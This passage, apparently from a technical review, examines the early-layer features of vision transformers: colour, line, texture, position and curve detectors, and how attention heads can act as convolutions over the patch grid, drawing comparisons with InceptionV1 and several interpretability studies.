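The neurons were a weak baseline, though. They appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, and there is little reason to expect those to be interpretable. The MLP's hidden units would have been a stronger baseline and closer to the neurons in InceptionV1, which also come after a nonlinearity. The ratings measured only whether a set of pictures seemed to have something in common, not whether anyone could use a description to predict when the feature would be active.

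### What the features in the first layers look like

Four of the survey's 11 categories cover most of early vision. "Line" means a straight or curved line within a patch, "shape" means a distinct geometric form such as a circle or rectangle, "colour" means anything to do with colour, and "texture" means a repeated pattern. A fifth category covers features tied to a fixed position in the image, which have no counterpart in the InceptionV1 catalogue. The other six are objects, backgrounds, other semantic concepts, miscellaneous patterns, features with several unrelated meanings, and features that nobody could interpret.

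The paper charts the share of each category but gives no percentages in the text. It describes colour and line as typical of the early layers, and objects and other semantic features as more common in later ones. DINOv2 and CLIP follow a similar pattern to the ViT trained on labels.

Individual examples give a better idea of what these categories contain. For several images, the team traced which features in each layer contributed most to the classification:

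| Image and model | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign, supervised ViT | stripes | diagonal lines | curves |
| Tabby cat, supervised ViT | – | fur texture | fur texture, whiskers |
| Keyboard, DINOv2 | lines between keys | lines between keys | texture |
| Goose, DINOv2 | white, grey | – | edge regions |
| Wall clock, CLIP | background | background | – |

A dash means the example's description doesn't mention a feature in that layer. In the street sign, all the features respond to the lettering, and features for letters and numerals appear from layer 3 onwards. InceptionV1 also has fur and whisker detectors, but its catalogue lists them in mixed3b, the last of its five early layers.

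These descriptions need some caution because they depend partly on what the example image shows. A feature that is active on fur in a photograph of a cat may respond to any fine, streaky texture. The team reduced this problem by looking at each feature's top patches across the dataset, but did not eliminate it.

### Labels computed from whole images

An automatic survey by Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), *From Colors to Classes*, produced similar findings about colour. It covers four ViTs with 12 blocks each: one trained on labels, DINOv2, CLIP and MAE. For every block, the researchers labelled the 768 outputs of the MLP's last layer. The MLP adds these outputs to the residual stream, so they use the stream's coordinates and the rotation argument applies to them too.

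The labels come from a method called CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP as a judge of whether a word fits an image. CLIP turns each of 113,305 test images into a vector $i_i$ and each of the 20,000 most common English words into a vector $t_j$. The product $i_i\cdot t_j$ measures how well they match. The method then finds the set $B_k$ of images that activate neuron $k$ most and gives every word $c$ a score:

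$$\mathrm{sim}(c,k) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[p(c\mid B_k)\big] - \lambda \log p(c)$$

The first term is high if the word fits those images. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, lowers the score of words that fit almost any image. The neuron's label is the word with the highest score.

Dorszewski and colleagues kept only neurons that scored above their layer's average, which left on average between 309 and 331 of the 768, depending on the model. They sorted the 1,450 words still in use into nine categories with help from two AI chatbots, then checked the result by hand.

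Colour was the largest category of neuron label in the first layer of all four models and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were common in early and middle layers, especially in MAE, where they accounted for almost half of the labelled neurons in the middle layers. Labels were more repetitive in early layers, where each layer's labels contained fewer than 100 different words, about half as many as in late layers. For example, 19 neurons in the first layer of the supervised ViT had the label "green". The same procedure gave a similar progression in ResNet50, a convolutional network.

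However, the method could hardly have found edge detectors, because it labels whole images. Almost every photograph contains vertical edges, so the photographs that most strongly activate a vertical-edge detector have little in common that a word could describe. The method also has no category for lines, edges or curves among its nine.

Working with whole images may also favour colour. CLIP-Dissect needs a single number for each image, but a neuron has a separate value at every token. Suppose we get that number by averaging over the $N$ patches. For a unit that responds linearly to the pixels, with weights $w$, the average is

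$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n w^\top x_n = w^\top \bar{x} \approx \sum_k \Big(\sum_{u,v} w(u,v,k)\Big)\,\bar{c}_k$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the patches in the image and $\bar{c}_k$ is the image's average value for colour $k$. Edges in different places mostly cancel out in $\bar{x}$, so it is almost uniform. Even an edge filter would then rank images largely by their colour, unless its weights summed exactly to zero. Using the classification token instead would probably have a similar effect in block 1, because this token collects weighted averages over the patches.

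The neurons in this survey come after a nonlinearity, so the calculation only suggests a bias towards colour and doesn't show that the bias produced the result. Labelling an untrained ViT with the same method would show how large the bias is. The threshold wouldn't reveal it, because some neurons in any layer score above the layer's average, even in an untrained network.

The agreement between the two surveys is still some evidence, because the hand-labelled survey identified colour features from individual patches, without this averaging, and the automatic survey doesn't depend on an SAE.

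### Images optimised for a unit

Feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit, so it needs neither a dictionary nor a word list. *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) applied it to ViTs. Images optimised for the MLP's hidden units were clearer than those optimised for the queries, keys and values inside attention, which were hard to interpret. The MLP images progressed from abstract patterns in early layers to objects in late ones. One would expect the MLP images to be clearer if the privileged basis makes single hidden units more meaningful.

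In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) instead optimised images for single coordinates of the residual stream in ViT-B/16. Their method represents the image as a sum of waves and adjusts the waves' strengths and phases over 1,000 steps. At each step, it shifts, rescales or rotates the image at random, so the result doesn't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

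The images for layers 1 and 2 had fine, repeated patterns of dots, lines and stripes. Those for layers 3 and 4 had more structured groupings, and by layer 5 the patterns were complex and organised across the whole image. For comparison, Zhu and Cangelosi describe many early channels of MobileNet, a convolutional network, as "Gabor-like".

The stripes are consistent with line detectors, but the repetition may come from the method. Zhu and Cangelosi combined a coordinate's activation over all tokens into one objective. If a unit responds to each patch with weights $w$ and the objective is the sum, then

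$$f = \sum_n w^\top x_n, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n} = w \quad\text{for every patch } n$$

so each step adds the same pattern to every patch. The result is one patch filter repeated across the image like wallpaper, even if the unit has no preference for repetition. The random shifts and rotations work against exact tiling, and attention and the MLP make the real calculation more complicated. Still, periodic patterns are what this objective should produce in the first layers. Optimising the activation at a single token would remove the effect. One could also measure the period of the patterns, because a period of 16 pixels would point to the patch grid.

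The hand-labelling team decided against optimised images, arguing that they are less effective than the images that activate a unit most and tend to be harder to interpret in ViTs.

Taken together, the four studies differ in both the unit and the kind of evidence:

| Study | Unit | Evidence | Early layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | SAE feature | top patches and images, labelled by people | colour, lines |
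| Dorszewski and colleagues | MLP output | top images, labelled by CLIP | colour, then texture |
| Zhu and Cangelosi | residual-stream coordinate | optimised images, judged by eye | dots, lines, stripes |
| Ghiasi and colleagues | MLP hidden unit | optimised images, judged by eye | abstract patterns |

### What kind of colour feature?

The InceptionV1 catalogue distinguishes colour contrasts, single colours, and one colour surrounded by its opposite. The hand-labelled survey puts all of these into one category, which it defines as consistent colour, abrupt changes of colour, or other colour-related properties.

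The paper's examples include at least two of the families. Flat colours are the most common. Green features contribute to the recognition of a Granny Smith apple from layer 0 to layer 5, and a greyish feature in layer 1 contributes to the recognition of a teapot. The paper also describes colour-contrast features in layer 0, which contribute to a line detector in layer 1. None of these examples is clearly a centre-surround unit. The closest is perhaps a layer-1 feature for the highlights on the teapot, since a highlight is a bright spot on a darker surface. But that feature might respond only to brightness.

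Artificial patches could tell the three families apart. The table gives the expected responses for units tuned to green and purple, with vertical boundaries and equal areas of the two colours in the split patches:

| Patch | Flat green unit | Green-left, purple-right unit | Green-centre unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All green | strong | near zero | near zero |
| Green left, purple right | medium | strong | near zero |
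| Purple left, green right | medium | none | near zero |
| Green disc on purple | depends on size of disc | near zero | strong |
| Purple disc on green | depends on size of disc | near zero | none |

All three kinds of response can be linear in the pixels, so an invertible patch embedding already makes them available before block 1. The test would show which of these directions the SAE learns, and hence which ones are active sparsely enough in real images for it to learn them.

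### Simple or complex lines?

The "line" category is just as broad. It covers straight and curved lines, so it could include Gabor filters, complex Gabors, line detectors and tiny curves. A feature that responds to regular stripes might count as either line or texture.

The distinction between Gabors and complex Gabors is the most informative one because only complex Gabors require a nonlinearity. The first MLP of a ViT could build them, but training may not produce them. Apart from a study of position, the hand-labelled survey measured tuning only for curves, so its line features could be simple or complex. It is unclear whether anyone has tested a ViT for complex Gabors.

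Neuroscience has a standard test for this. The experimenter shows a striped pattern, moves it through one full cycle, and records the response $r(\varphi)$ at each phase $\varphi$. Let $F_0$ be the average response and $F_1$ the size of the part that rises and falls once per cycle. For a simple unit that ends in a ReLU,

$$r(\varphi) = R\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\varphi), \qquad F_0 = \frac{R}{\pi}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{R}{2}, \qquad \frac{F_1}{F_0} = \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.57$$

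A unit that adds opposite pairs has the response $R\,|\cos\varphi|$, which rises and falls twice per cycle, so $F_1$ and the ratio $F_1/F_0$ are both zero. Neuroscientists usually call a cell simple if this ratio is above 1 and complex if it is below. Stripes with a period of 8 or 16 pixels would be convenient for ViT-B/16 because they look the same in every patch, and moving them changes the phase by the same amount in each one.

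Applying this test to all the "line" features in layers 0, 1 and 2 would take little work once the SAEs are available. It would also help to determine what "layer 0" refers to, since complex units could not exist before the first nonlinearity.

### Would a second SAE find the same features?

One objection to all SAE results is that training a second SAE on the same activations can give a different dictionary, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) add in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* that an SAE may split one feature into several or mix several into one.

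For early vision, this is a bigger problem for individual features than for families of features. Suppose a layer represents lines at every angle. One SAE might learn eight detectors, at 0, 22.5, 45 degrees and so on, while another might learn eight that are each rotated a further 11.25 degrees. Both SAEs could reconstruct the activations equally well, even though no detector in one would exactly match a detector in the other. But a researcher would conclude from either SAE that the layer has line detectors covering all angles. The same applies to hues around the colour circle.

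The hand-labelled survey provides some support for this view. It used separate SAEs for three models trained in different ways, and the mix of feature categories changed with depth in much the same way in each model. The direct test, which the survey didn't include, would be to train several SAEs on the same layer from different random starts, match their features, and compare the share of each category. If the shares agreed, claims about families would hold even where individual features didn't match.

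There is also good evidence that the network depends on the directions in the dictionary. Keeping only the features identified as important for an image's class preserved 94 per cent of the supervised ViT's class score, averaged over sets of many sizes. Randomly chosen features preserved 30 per cent, and neurons chosen by the same method preserved 61 per cent. But these figures cover all layers together, and they don't test the labels, since an important feature could still have the wrong name.

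The team acknowledges that the labels are subjective. They wrote definitions for the categories, grouped similar features and repeatedly checked one another's interpretations, but they don't report how often two people independently chose the same category. The 16 outside raters judged only whether features were interpretable, not whether the categories were right. Automatic labels avoid this subjectivity, but they depend on a fixed list of words, and the team argues that they miss subtle concepts that CLIP can't represent.

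*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* promises the release of its SAE weights and all 6,600 annotations, which would let other people relabel the features without knowing the original categories. For early features, testing with artificial patches would be even better than relabelling, because colour, angle and width are easy to control and a wrong label would quickly lead to a wrong prediction of how the feature responds.

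### When do early features form?

Järve and colleagues used SAEs to follow features through training. They trained a ViT-Tiny with 12 blocks and 192 channels on ImageNet for 300 epochs, saved it at many points along the way, and trained an SAE with 960 entries for each layer of each saved version. To follow feature $k$ from one layer and epoch, $A$, to another, $B$, they calculated

$$r_k = \max\Big(\rho\big(z_k^{A},\,z_k^{B\leftarrow A}\big),\;\; \max_j \rho\big(z_k^{A},\,z_j^{B}\big)\Big)$$

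Here $z_k^A$ lists the feature's activations on the test images, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation, which is high when two lists put the images in a similar order. The first term applies the original SAE to the activations at $B$. The second takes the best match among the features of the SAE trained at $B$, since the same feature may now have a different direction.

Most features that moved between layers moved to earlier ones, mainly in the first part of training. Where this movement was strongest, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. No more than about 4 per cent of features moved deeper at any point. Features also became more class-specific during training. In a sample from several layers, 70 of 825 features were specific to one class after the first epoch, compared with 461 of 1,406 at the end.

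This fits the idea that general features come first and class-specific ones later. But the deeper layers settled earlier than the first layers, which is unexpected if the network learned edge and colour detectors first and then built on them. Järve and colleagues trained one model on each of two datasets, and they list repeating the experiment with different random starts as future work.

The results don't show when edge or colour detectors form, because the SAEs used only the classification token. Before block 1, this token is the same for every image. In block 1 it receives weighted averages over all the patches, so it is poorly suited to finding an edge at one position. The token also has little information about the image at that stage, which could explain some of the instability in the first layers.

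Järve and colleagues note that their method would also work on patch tokens. Another approach would be to feed artificial patches to each saved version of the network and train a linear classifier to recognise a property of the patches from their tokens. The response of a fixed edge filter would be a poor choice of property, since a classifier could often recover it from an untrained network's tokens. Orientation regardless of phase would be better because computing it requires a nonlinearity. Comparing each saved version with the untrained network would show how much of the classifier's accuracy came from training the network.

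## How do the first blocks combine neighbouring patches?

The first blocks of a ViT combine neighbouring patches through attention, which can reproduce a convolution over the patch grid if it has enough heads and suitable position information. Trained ViTs often have heads in their first blocks that attend mostly to nearby patches. The usual measurement records how far away a head attends but not in which direction, so it can't show that these heads work like a convolution. Some features in the first layers still depend on how a pattern lines up with the patch grid.

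### Nine heads that act as a 3 × 3 filter

An attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel. For token $q$, head $h$ gives every token $k$ a weight $A^h_{qk}$, and the layer's output is

$$o_q = \sum_h \sum_k A^h_{qk}\, W^h z_k$$

where the matrix $W^h$ determines what head $h$ copies from a token and where it writes the result. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, prove that such a layer can express any convolution. Suppose head $h$ always puts all its weight on the token at a fixed offset $\Delta_h$, such as the one immediately to the right. Then only one term of the inner sum remains:

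$$o_q = \sum_h W^h z_{q+\Delta_h}$$

With nine heads, one for the patch itself and one for each of its eight neighbours, this is a 3 × 3 convolution over the patch grid. Each matrix $W^h$ holds the filter's weights for one of the nine positions.

Combining neighbouring patches gives tokens overlapping windows, which the patch embedding lacks. In ViT-B/16, each output then depends on 48 × 48 pixels, and the windows of two horizontally adjacent tokens share 32 of their 48 columns. Suppose one coordinate holds a patch's brightness, and four patches in a row have brightness 2, 2, 8 and 8. If one head takes the patch itself with weight −1 and another takes its right neighbour with weight +1, their sum is 0, 6 and 0 at the first three patches. The 6 marks an edge that lies exactly on the border between the second and third patches.

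The same calculation shows what a hidden unit in the next MLP could detect. If we ignore LayerNorm and the residual connection, a unit with weights $w_j$ applies the patch filter $(W^hE)^\top w_j$ at offset $\Delta_h$. Together, the nine patch filters form one 48 × 48 pixel filter, which could be a Gabor or a curve that crosses several patches.

### What the position information has to supply

A head can only attend to a fixed offset if its scores depend on where the patches are and not on what they contain. Cordonnier and colleagues achieve this with a relative position encoding, which gives the head the offset $\delta = k - q$ between two patches. They ignore the content and set the score to

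$$s_{qk} = -\alpha\,\lVert\delta-\Delta_h\rVert^2$$

plus a constant, which makes no difference because attention turns scores into weights with a softmax. The score is highest at the target offset, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply it falls elsewhere. Away from the image's edges, the target patch receives about 32 per cent of the weight with $\alpha = 1$, 83 per cent with $\alpha = 3$ and 97 per cent with $\alpha = 5$. An exact convolution would need an infinite $\alpha$, but Cordonnier and colleagues calculate that 46 is enough in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

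A patch at the edge of the image may lack the neighbour that a head targets. A convolution usually fills the missing positions with zeros, but a head's attention weights must still sum to one. In the rightmost column, the head for the right neighbour therefore makes each patch attend to itself, because it is the nearest available patch. Cordonnier and colleagues fix this by adding a border of zeros around the input, but an ordinary ViT has no such border.

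An ordinary ViT also lacks this relative encoding, since it adds an absolute position vector $p_n$ to each token. If $c_n$ is the rest of the token and $M$ combines the head's query and key matrices, the score splits into four terms:

$$(c_q+p_q)^\top M\,(c_k+p_k) = c_q^\top M c_k + c_q^\top M p_k + p_q^\top M c_k + p_q^\top M p_k$$

Only the last term is the same for every image. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* that the exact construction fails here because a head can't separate this term from the others.

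A head could still come close if $M$ mainly used directions in which position vectors vary a lot and patch content varies little. Waves are a convenient form for the position vectors. In one dimension, let $p_n = (\cos\omega n, \sin\omega n)$ and let $M$ rotate by the angle $-\omega\Delta$. Then

$$p_q^\top M p_k = \cos\big(\omega(k-q-\Delta)\big)$$

which peaks at the offset $\Delta$ wherever $q$ is. Several frequencies together make the peak sharper and stop it from repeating across the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that learned position vectors are more similar for patches that are close together or in the same row or column, and sometimes have a sinusoidal structure.

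They also compared different encodings in ViT-B/16 by training a linear classifier on five labelled images per class. Accuracy was 61.4 per cent without position information, 64.2 with the usual learned absolute vectors and 64.0 with a relative encoding. The absolute vectors did no worse than the relative encoding on this test, even though the proof doesn't cover them. Accuracy fell only modestly without position information, as it did for MoCo v3.

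### What an ordinary attention layer has room for

Li and colleagues extend the proof to convolutions over pixels when the tokens are patches. For a filter $K$ pixels wide and patches $P$ pixels wide, their construction uses

$$\left(2\left\lceil\frac{K-1}{2P}\right\rceil+1\right)^2$$

heads. With 16-pixel patches, nine heads are enough for any filter up to 31 pixels wide, because its window never extends beyond the adjacent patches. If every pixel were a separate token, a 7 × 7 filter could need 49 heads. Li and colleagues also prove that eight heads are too few for some filters, even 3 × 3 ones. ViT-B has 12 heads, but a typical ViT-S has only six.

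The proof also assumes two things that aren't true of ViT-B. The first is that each head can copy a whole token, but a ViT-B head has 64 dimensions and a token has 768. The second is that the output has room for a separate result for every pixel. With 64 filters and 16 × 16 pixels per patch, that would take 16,384 numbers per token. So an attention layer in ViT-B can't reproduce a full-resolution version of InceptionV1's first layer.

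Detecting edges at patch borders requires much less information from the neighbouring patch. The column of pixels next to the border contains 16 × 3 = 48 numbers, so a single 64-dimensional head could copy all of it. The network could then compare the two sides of the border in detail, although it would need other heads for the other borders.

### Do trained networks learn fixed offsets?

The clearest evidence comes from small networks with relative position encodings. Cordonnier and colleagues trained such networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. The networks had six attention layers with nine heads each and took patches of 2 × 2 pixels as input.

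In one version, each head used the score above, with an offset and sharpness learned in training. The offsets started at random positions near the patch and spread out into a grid around it. In the first two layers they stayed close to the patch, and in deeper layers some moved further away. This network reached 93.8 per cent accuracy, the same as a small ResNet. The formula forces each head to attend to one round area, so the experiment shows where heads learn to attend, but not whether they would learn this shape without the constraint.

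A second version learned its relative position encoding from random initial values, still without using content. Some heads in the first two layers, and a few in the third, learned to attend to a single position at a fixed offset. Others attended to symmetrical patterns or distant positions. When Cordonnier and colleagues also used content to compute the attention scores, some heads in layers 2 and 3 still attended at fixed offsets from the query position. Accuracy was lower in both versions, at 91.8 per cent without content and 87.1 per cent with it.

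The networks didn't seem to need a complete 3 × 3 set. In another version, where heads could attend to elongated areas, the team removed 15 of the 54 heads because they attended to very thin stripes or almost evenly to everything. This left fewer than nine heads in each of the first five layers, but accuracy recovered after a little more training.

Some researchers instead build convolution into the starting weights. Li and colleagues train a network with convolutions in place of attention, convert the convolutions into attention heads and continue training the network, which helps when data is scarce. *ConViT* (2021) replaces some attention layers with ones that can start out as convolutions. These designs can make local attention useful early in training, but they don't show that an ordinary ViT learns it without them.

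### Measuring how far a head attends

For ordinary ViTs, the standard measure is mean attention distance. If $r_q$ is the row and column of patch $q$, and there are $N$ patches of $P$ pixels, then for one image

$$D_h = \frac{P}{N}\sum_q\sum_k A^h_{qk}\,\lVert r_q-r_k\rVert$$

The result is the distance in pixels between a patch and the places its head attends to, weighted by attention. Researchers then average it over many images. The table gives values for a few imaginary heads in ViT-B/16, ignoring effects at the image's edges for the second and third:

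| Where the head attends | Mean attention distance |
|---|---|
| The patch itself | 0 pixels |
| The right neighbour | 16 pixels |
| Evenly over the surrounding 3 × 3 patches | 17 pixels |
| 86 per cent to the patch itself, 14 per cent evenly over the image | 16 pixels |
| Evenly over the image | 116 pixels |

Only the second head attends to a single fixed neighbour. The fourth has the same attention distance but gives little weight to the surrounding patches, and the third blurs them together. So a short attention distance is consistent with convolution but doesn't prove it.

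The classification token also complicates the measurement because it has no position in the image. The code in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* by Roy Gosthipaty and Paul (2022) removes this token but doesn't rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. A head that gives 86 per cent of its attention to the classification token and spreads the rest over the image would again score 16 pixels and look local. The same could happen with the register tokens in some versions of DINOv2, extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch.

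A more informative measure would be the average weight at each offset,

$$a_h(\delta) = \frac{1}{N_\delta}\sum_q A^h_{q,\,q+\delta}$$

where $N_\delta$ is the number of patches that have a neighbour at offset $\delta$. A head that works like one position of a convolution should have a value near 1 at one offset and near 0 everywhere else, for every image. Heads for the eight directions would appear as eight separate peaks.

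### Local attention and the amount of training data

In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured attention distance in their ViTs using 128 images. In the low layers, some heads attended to most of the image and others only to a small area at or near the patch. Attention distance grew with depth, and most heads in the second half of the network attended widely.

Local attention was less pronounced in hybrid models, which process the image with a ResNet before the transformer, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that it may do a similar job to early convolutions. This is plausible because local attention would add less after the ResNet has already combined neighbouring pixels.

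In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) found that local attention depended on training data. They measured how far each head attended, averaged across 5,000 images. ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 had both local and global heads in their lowest layers after training on JFT-300M, but their lowest layers didn't learn to attend locally after training only on ImageNet, which is over 200 times smaller. The ImageNet-only models were also much less accurate. In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' tests, ViT-L/16 reached 76.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet without JFT-300M and 87.1 per cent with it.

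Raghu and colleagues conclude that using local information early is probably important for good performance. But more data improves many parts of a network at once, so the comparison doesn't show that local heads caused the higher accuracy. A better test would be to force some heads in an ImageNet-trained ViT-L to attend locally, and the same number in a control model to attend globally.

They did find that the local heads produce something closer to a convolutional network's early layers. They took groups of heads from the first block, from the most local to the most global, and compared each group's output with low layers of a ResNet. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), starts with a table for each network of how similar every pair of images is, and then compares the two tables:

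$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K', L'\rangle}{\lVert K'\rVert\,\lVert L'\rVert}$$

Here $K'$ and $L'$ are the tables after centring. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the result, so this comparison avoids the problem with single coordinates. Similarity fell steadily as the heads became more global. But CKA compares whole sets of activations, so it can't show whether the local heads helped build edges, colour contrasts or something else.

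Roy Gosthipaty and Paul seem to contradict the finding about data, but both findings may be right. Using 1,000 ImageNet images, they report that training on a larger dataset made attention more global, while learning from a convolutional teacher made it less so. Their comparison used ImageNet-21k instead of JFT-300M and described the whole network, whereas Raghu and colleagues focused on the lowest layers of very large models. More data could make early heads more local and late heads more global.

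The small CIFAR-10 networks learned local heads from far less data than either dataset contains. Their relative position encodings directly provided the offset between two patches, whereas an ordinary ViT has to infer the patch layout from its position vectors. The amount of data a network needs to learn local attention may therefore depend on its position encoding.

These measurements date from 2022 or earlier, and it is unclear whether anyone has published comparable ones for DINOv2, DINOv3 or SigLIP 2. DINOv3 would be especially interesting to measure because its rotary position embeddings build the offset between two patches into each attention score, which could make fixed-offset heads easier to learn.

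### A corner that has to fit inside a patch

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, feature L0#5 of the ViT trained on labels detects L-shaped corners. It is active when a corner lines up well with the patch grid, but not when the same corner is split across several patches.

This restriction is severe for all but the smallest corners. A corner of $a \times a$ pixels fits inside a 16-pixel patch in $(17-a)^2$ of the 256 possible alignments, which is 66 per cent for a 4-pixel corner, 32 per cent for an 8-pixel corner and 10 per cent for a 12-pixel corner. If L0#5 needs the whole corner in one patch, it misses about two thirds of randomly placed 8-pixel corners.

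A unit in InceptionV1's first layers has no such blind spots, because its windows overlap. It responds in almost the same way everywhere except near the image's border, where padding fills part of its window.

It is unclear whether layer 0 comes before or after block 1, and the implications of L0#5 for attention depend on which is true. If layer 0 comes before block 1, none of its features could join the two halves of a corner split across two patches. If it comes after, attention could already have joined them, and L0#5 would show that the network didn't use attention this way for this feature. Other features in the same layer might still combine patches.

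### Features for a place in the image

The study also found features that respond to a patch's position, which it calls position detectors. In early layers, they tend to be active for particular rows, columns or patches, and together they cover the whole grid. The team identified them automatically by calculating how much a feature's activity reveals about position:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\left[f_s\log\frac{f_s}{f}+(1-f_s)\log\frac{1-f_s}{1-f}\right]$$

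Here $T$ is the number of patches, $f_s$ is the share of images in which the feature is active at patch $s$, and $f$ is the average of $f_s$ over all patches. The mutual information $I$ is zero if the feature is active equally often at every patch. The team counted a feature as a position detector if $I$ was above 0.05, and reported that other reasonable thresholds gave similar results because position detectors were clearly separate from other features.

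With natural logarithms and a 14 × 14 grid, a feature that is always active in one row and never elsewhere scores 0.26. A feature that is always active at one patch and never elsewhere scores only 0.032, because it is inactive almost everywhere. The threshold would therefore miss a perfect single-patch detector but pass a two-patch detector, which scores 0.057.

Features that respond to content can also pass, because photographs have a typical layout. For example, a sky detector scores 0.059 if it is active in 30 per cent of images at every patch in the top half and 5 per cent at every patch in the bottom half. A simple check would be to use plain grey images, where a true position detector should still be active in its usual place but a sky detector should not.

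Position detectors in layer 0 are unsurprising, since the network adds a position vector to every token before block 1. Many of the detectors have the same row and column shapes that Dosovitskiy and colleagues saw in these vectors. A convolution has no such input, so its units can pick up position only indirectly, for instance from the padding at the border.

Deeper position detectors cover broader areas. In one circuit, two sharp detectors, L0#80 and L0#169, contribute to a broader one, L1#239. This in turn contributes to L3#509, which is active on the left side of objects. The team traced the circuit by estimating from gradients how much each feature affects the next:

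$$I(u\to d) = \nabla_d m\;\nabla_u d\;(u-u')$$

Here $u$ is the earlier feature's activation, $u'$ is its median across the dataset, $d$ is the later feature, and $m$ is the quantity to explain, in this case the activation of L3#509. Part of the effect also passes through the layer-2 error term, the part of the activations that the SAE can't reconstruct.

The team suggests that the broad detectors probably arise because attention mixes information about position. But an MLP could build them without attention, because each token already contains its own position. For example, a unit that adds a detector for row 3 to one for row 4 responds to both rows. Finding the left side of an object, however, requires comparing a patch with its surroundings. The circuit can't show how the network makes this comparison, because the method averages each feature over all tokens and skips the attention modules.

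### Do later heads combine what early heads gather?

One untested conjecture, modelled on induction circuits in language models, is that ViTs combine patches in two stages. In an induction circuit, an early head copies information about the previous token, and a later head uses it to continue a repeated sequence. In the ViT version, early heads would attend from each patch to its neighbours in several directions, and a head in a later block would gather the relevant features into one token. An MLP could then recognise that, say, a green diagonal next to a sideways U is part of a grasshopper's head.

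However, the second head may be unnecessary, because once a fixed-offset head has copied a neighbour's features into the central token, the MLP in the same block can combine them with the token's own. A later head would be more useful for combining information from further away.

To test the conjecture, one would first find heads with sharp peaks in $a_h(\delta)$ and a feature that responds to a pattern split between two patches. One would then change only one of those patches. If the early heads carry the information, replacing their outputs with the values from the unchanged image should cancel the effect on the feature. One would then repeat the replacement for heads in later blocks. If the effect disappears only when the early heads are replaced, the MLPs probably do the combining. If it also disappears when one particular later head is replaced, that would support the two-stage version.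 Replacing an equal number of other heads would show whether the effect is specific to the heads in the proposed circuit.

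## Do curve detectors form, and are they built the same way?

Vision transformers learn features for small curves. In a ViT trained on labels, researchers found SAE features that each respond to a curve at one angle and together cover the full circle. They also traced one curve feature in each of three ViTs back to line features in earlier layers. InceptionV1 builds its curves from lines too. But the test curves were small enough to fit inside one patch, and the tracing method doesn't account for where each line is in the image. The evidence is therefore much stronger that curve features form in ViTs than that ViTs and InceptionV1 build them the same way.

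### The tests that InceptionV1's curve neurons passed

In *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied ten neurons in mixed3b, the last of InceptionV1's five early layers. They separated four claims: curves cause the neurons to activate, rather than something that often accompanies curves; each neuron responds to many kinds of curve; each has no important second function; and the ten neurons together cover all orientations.

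Cammarata first sorted over 800 crops from photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated neuron 379. The crops that activated it strongly nearly all contained curves at the right angle. But the neuron is active in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and he could see no curve in many of the weak cases. The team therefore weighted each case by its activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's output. Closer analysis of crops labelled as unrelated often revealed a faint curve, so some of the rest was labelling error.

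Next, they drew their own curves and varied the angle and radius. The best drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Colour and fill made little difference. To check whether any shape with the right orientation would do, they also drew corners and gradually rounded them into arcs. The activation rose as the corners became rounder, so the neurons respond more strongly to curves than to corners. However, barely visible changes in angle or radius could change the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that the label "curve detector" does not convey.

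The team summarised the results in a radial tuning curve, which plots a neuron's activation for a curve at each angle as the distance from the centre in that direction. A curve detector produces one petal, and a complete family produces a flower. In conv2d2 and mixed3a, each petal has a fainter one on the opposite side, which the team calls an echo. The mixed3b neurons have no echoes, but their flower has two large gaps and some smaller ones. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two different angles, help to fill these gaps.

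These neurons are simple to trace backwards because, before ReLU, an input $x_i$ with weight $w_i$ contributes exactly $w_i x_i$ to a neuron's value. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues read from the weights the algorithm that the network uses to build curves from lines and edges. They then set the weights of a small network by hand to implement the same algorithm. Its artificial curve neurons responded to drawn curves much as the real ones did, across a range of angles and radii.

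### Many detectors or one continuous feature?

InceptionV1 may still represent curves at the angles missing from the mixed3b flower, because two neighbouring neurons that are both moderately active can represent an angle between them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained an SAE on the group of mixed3b filters that contains most of the curve neurons, and tested its features with the same kind of drawn curves. Some features closely matched known neurons, and others filled gaps between them.

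Gorton also examined neuron 359, one of the double curve neurons. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each of the two curves and one that still responded to both. When Gorton trained SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty, the double feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger. An SAE can separate the two curves only if they activate different combinations of the other neurons, so the layer as a whole distinguishes them even though neuron 359 doesn't. Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples, so it doesn't establish how many curve features the layer has.

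That number may not even have a definite answer. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that InceptionV1 represents curves with one continuous feature, which neurons and SAEs cut into slices. Their method resembles an SAE but replaces each single direction with a block of several:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g$$

The rows of $D_g$ are the directions in block $g$, and $z_g$ holds one number for each direction. $S$ contains the few blocks with the largest $\lVert z_g\rVert$. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly a feature is present, and the direction of $z_g$ can represent which version of the feature is present, such as a curve's angle.

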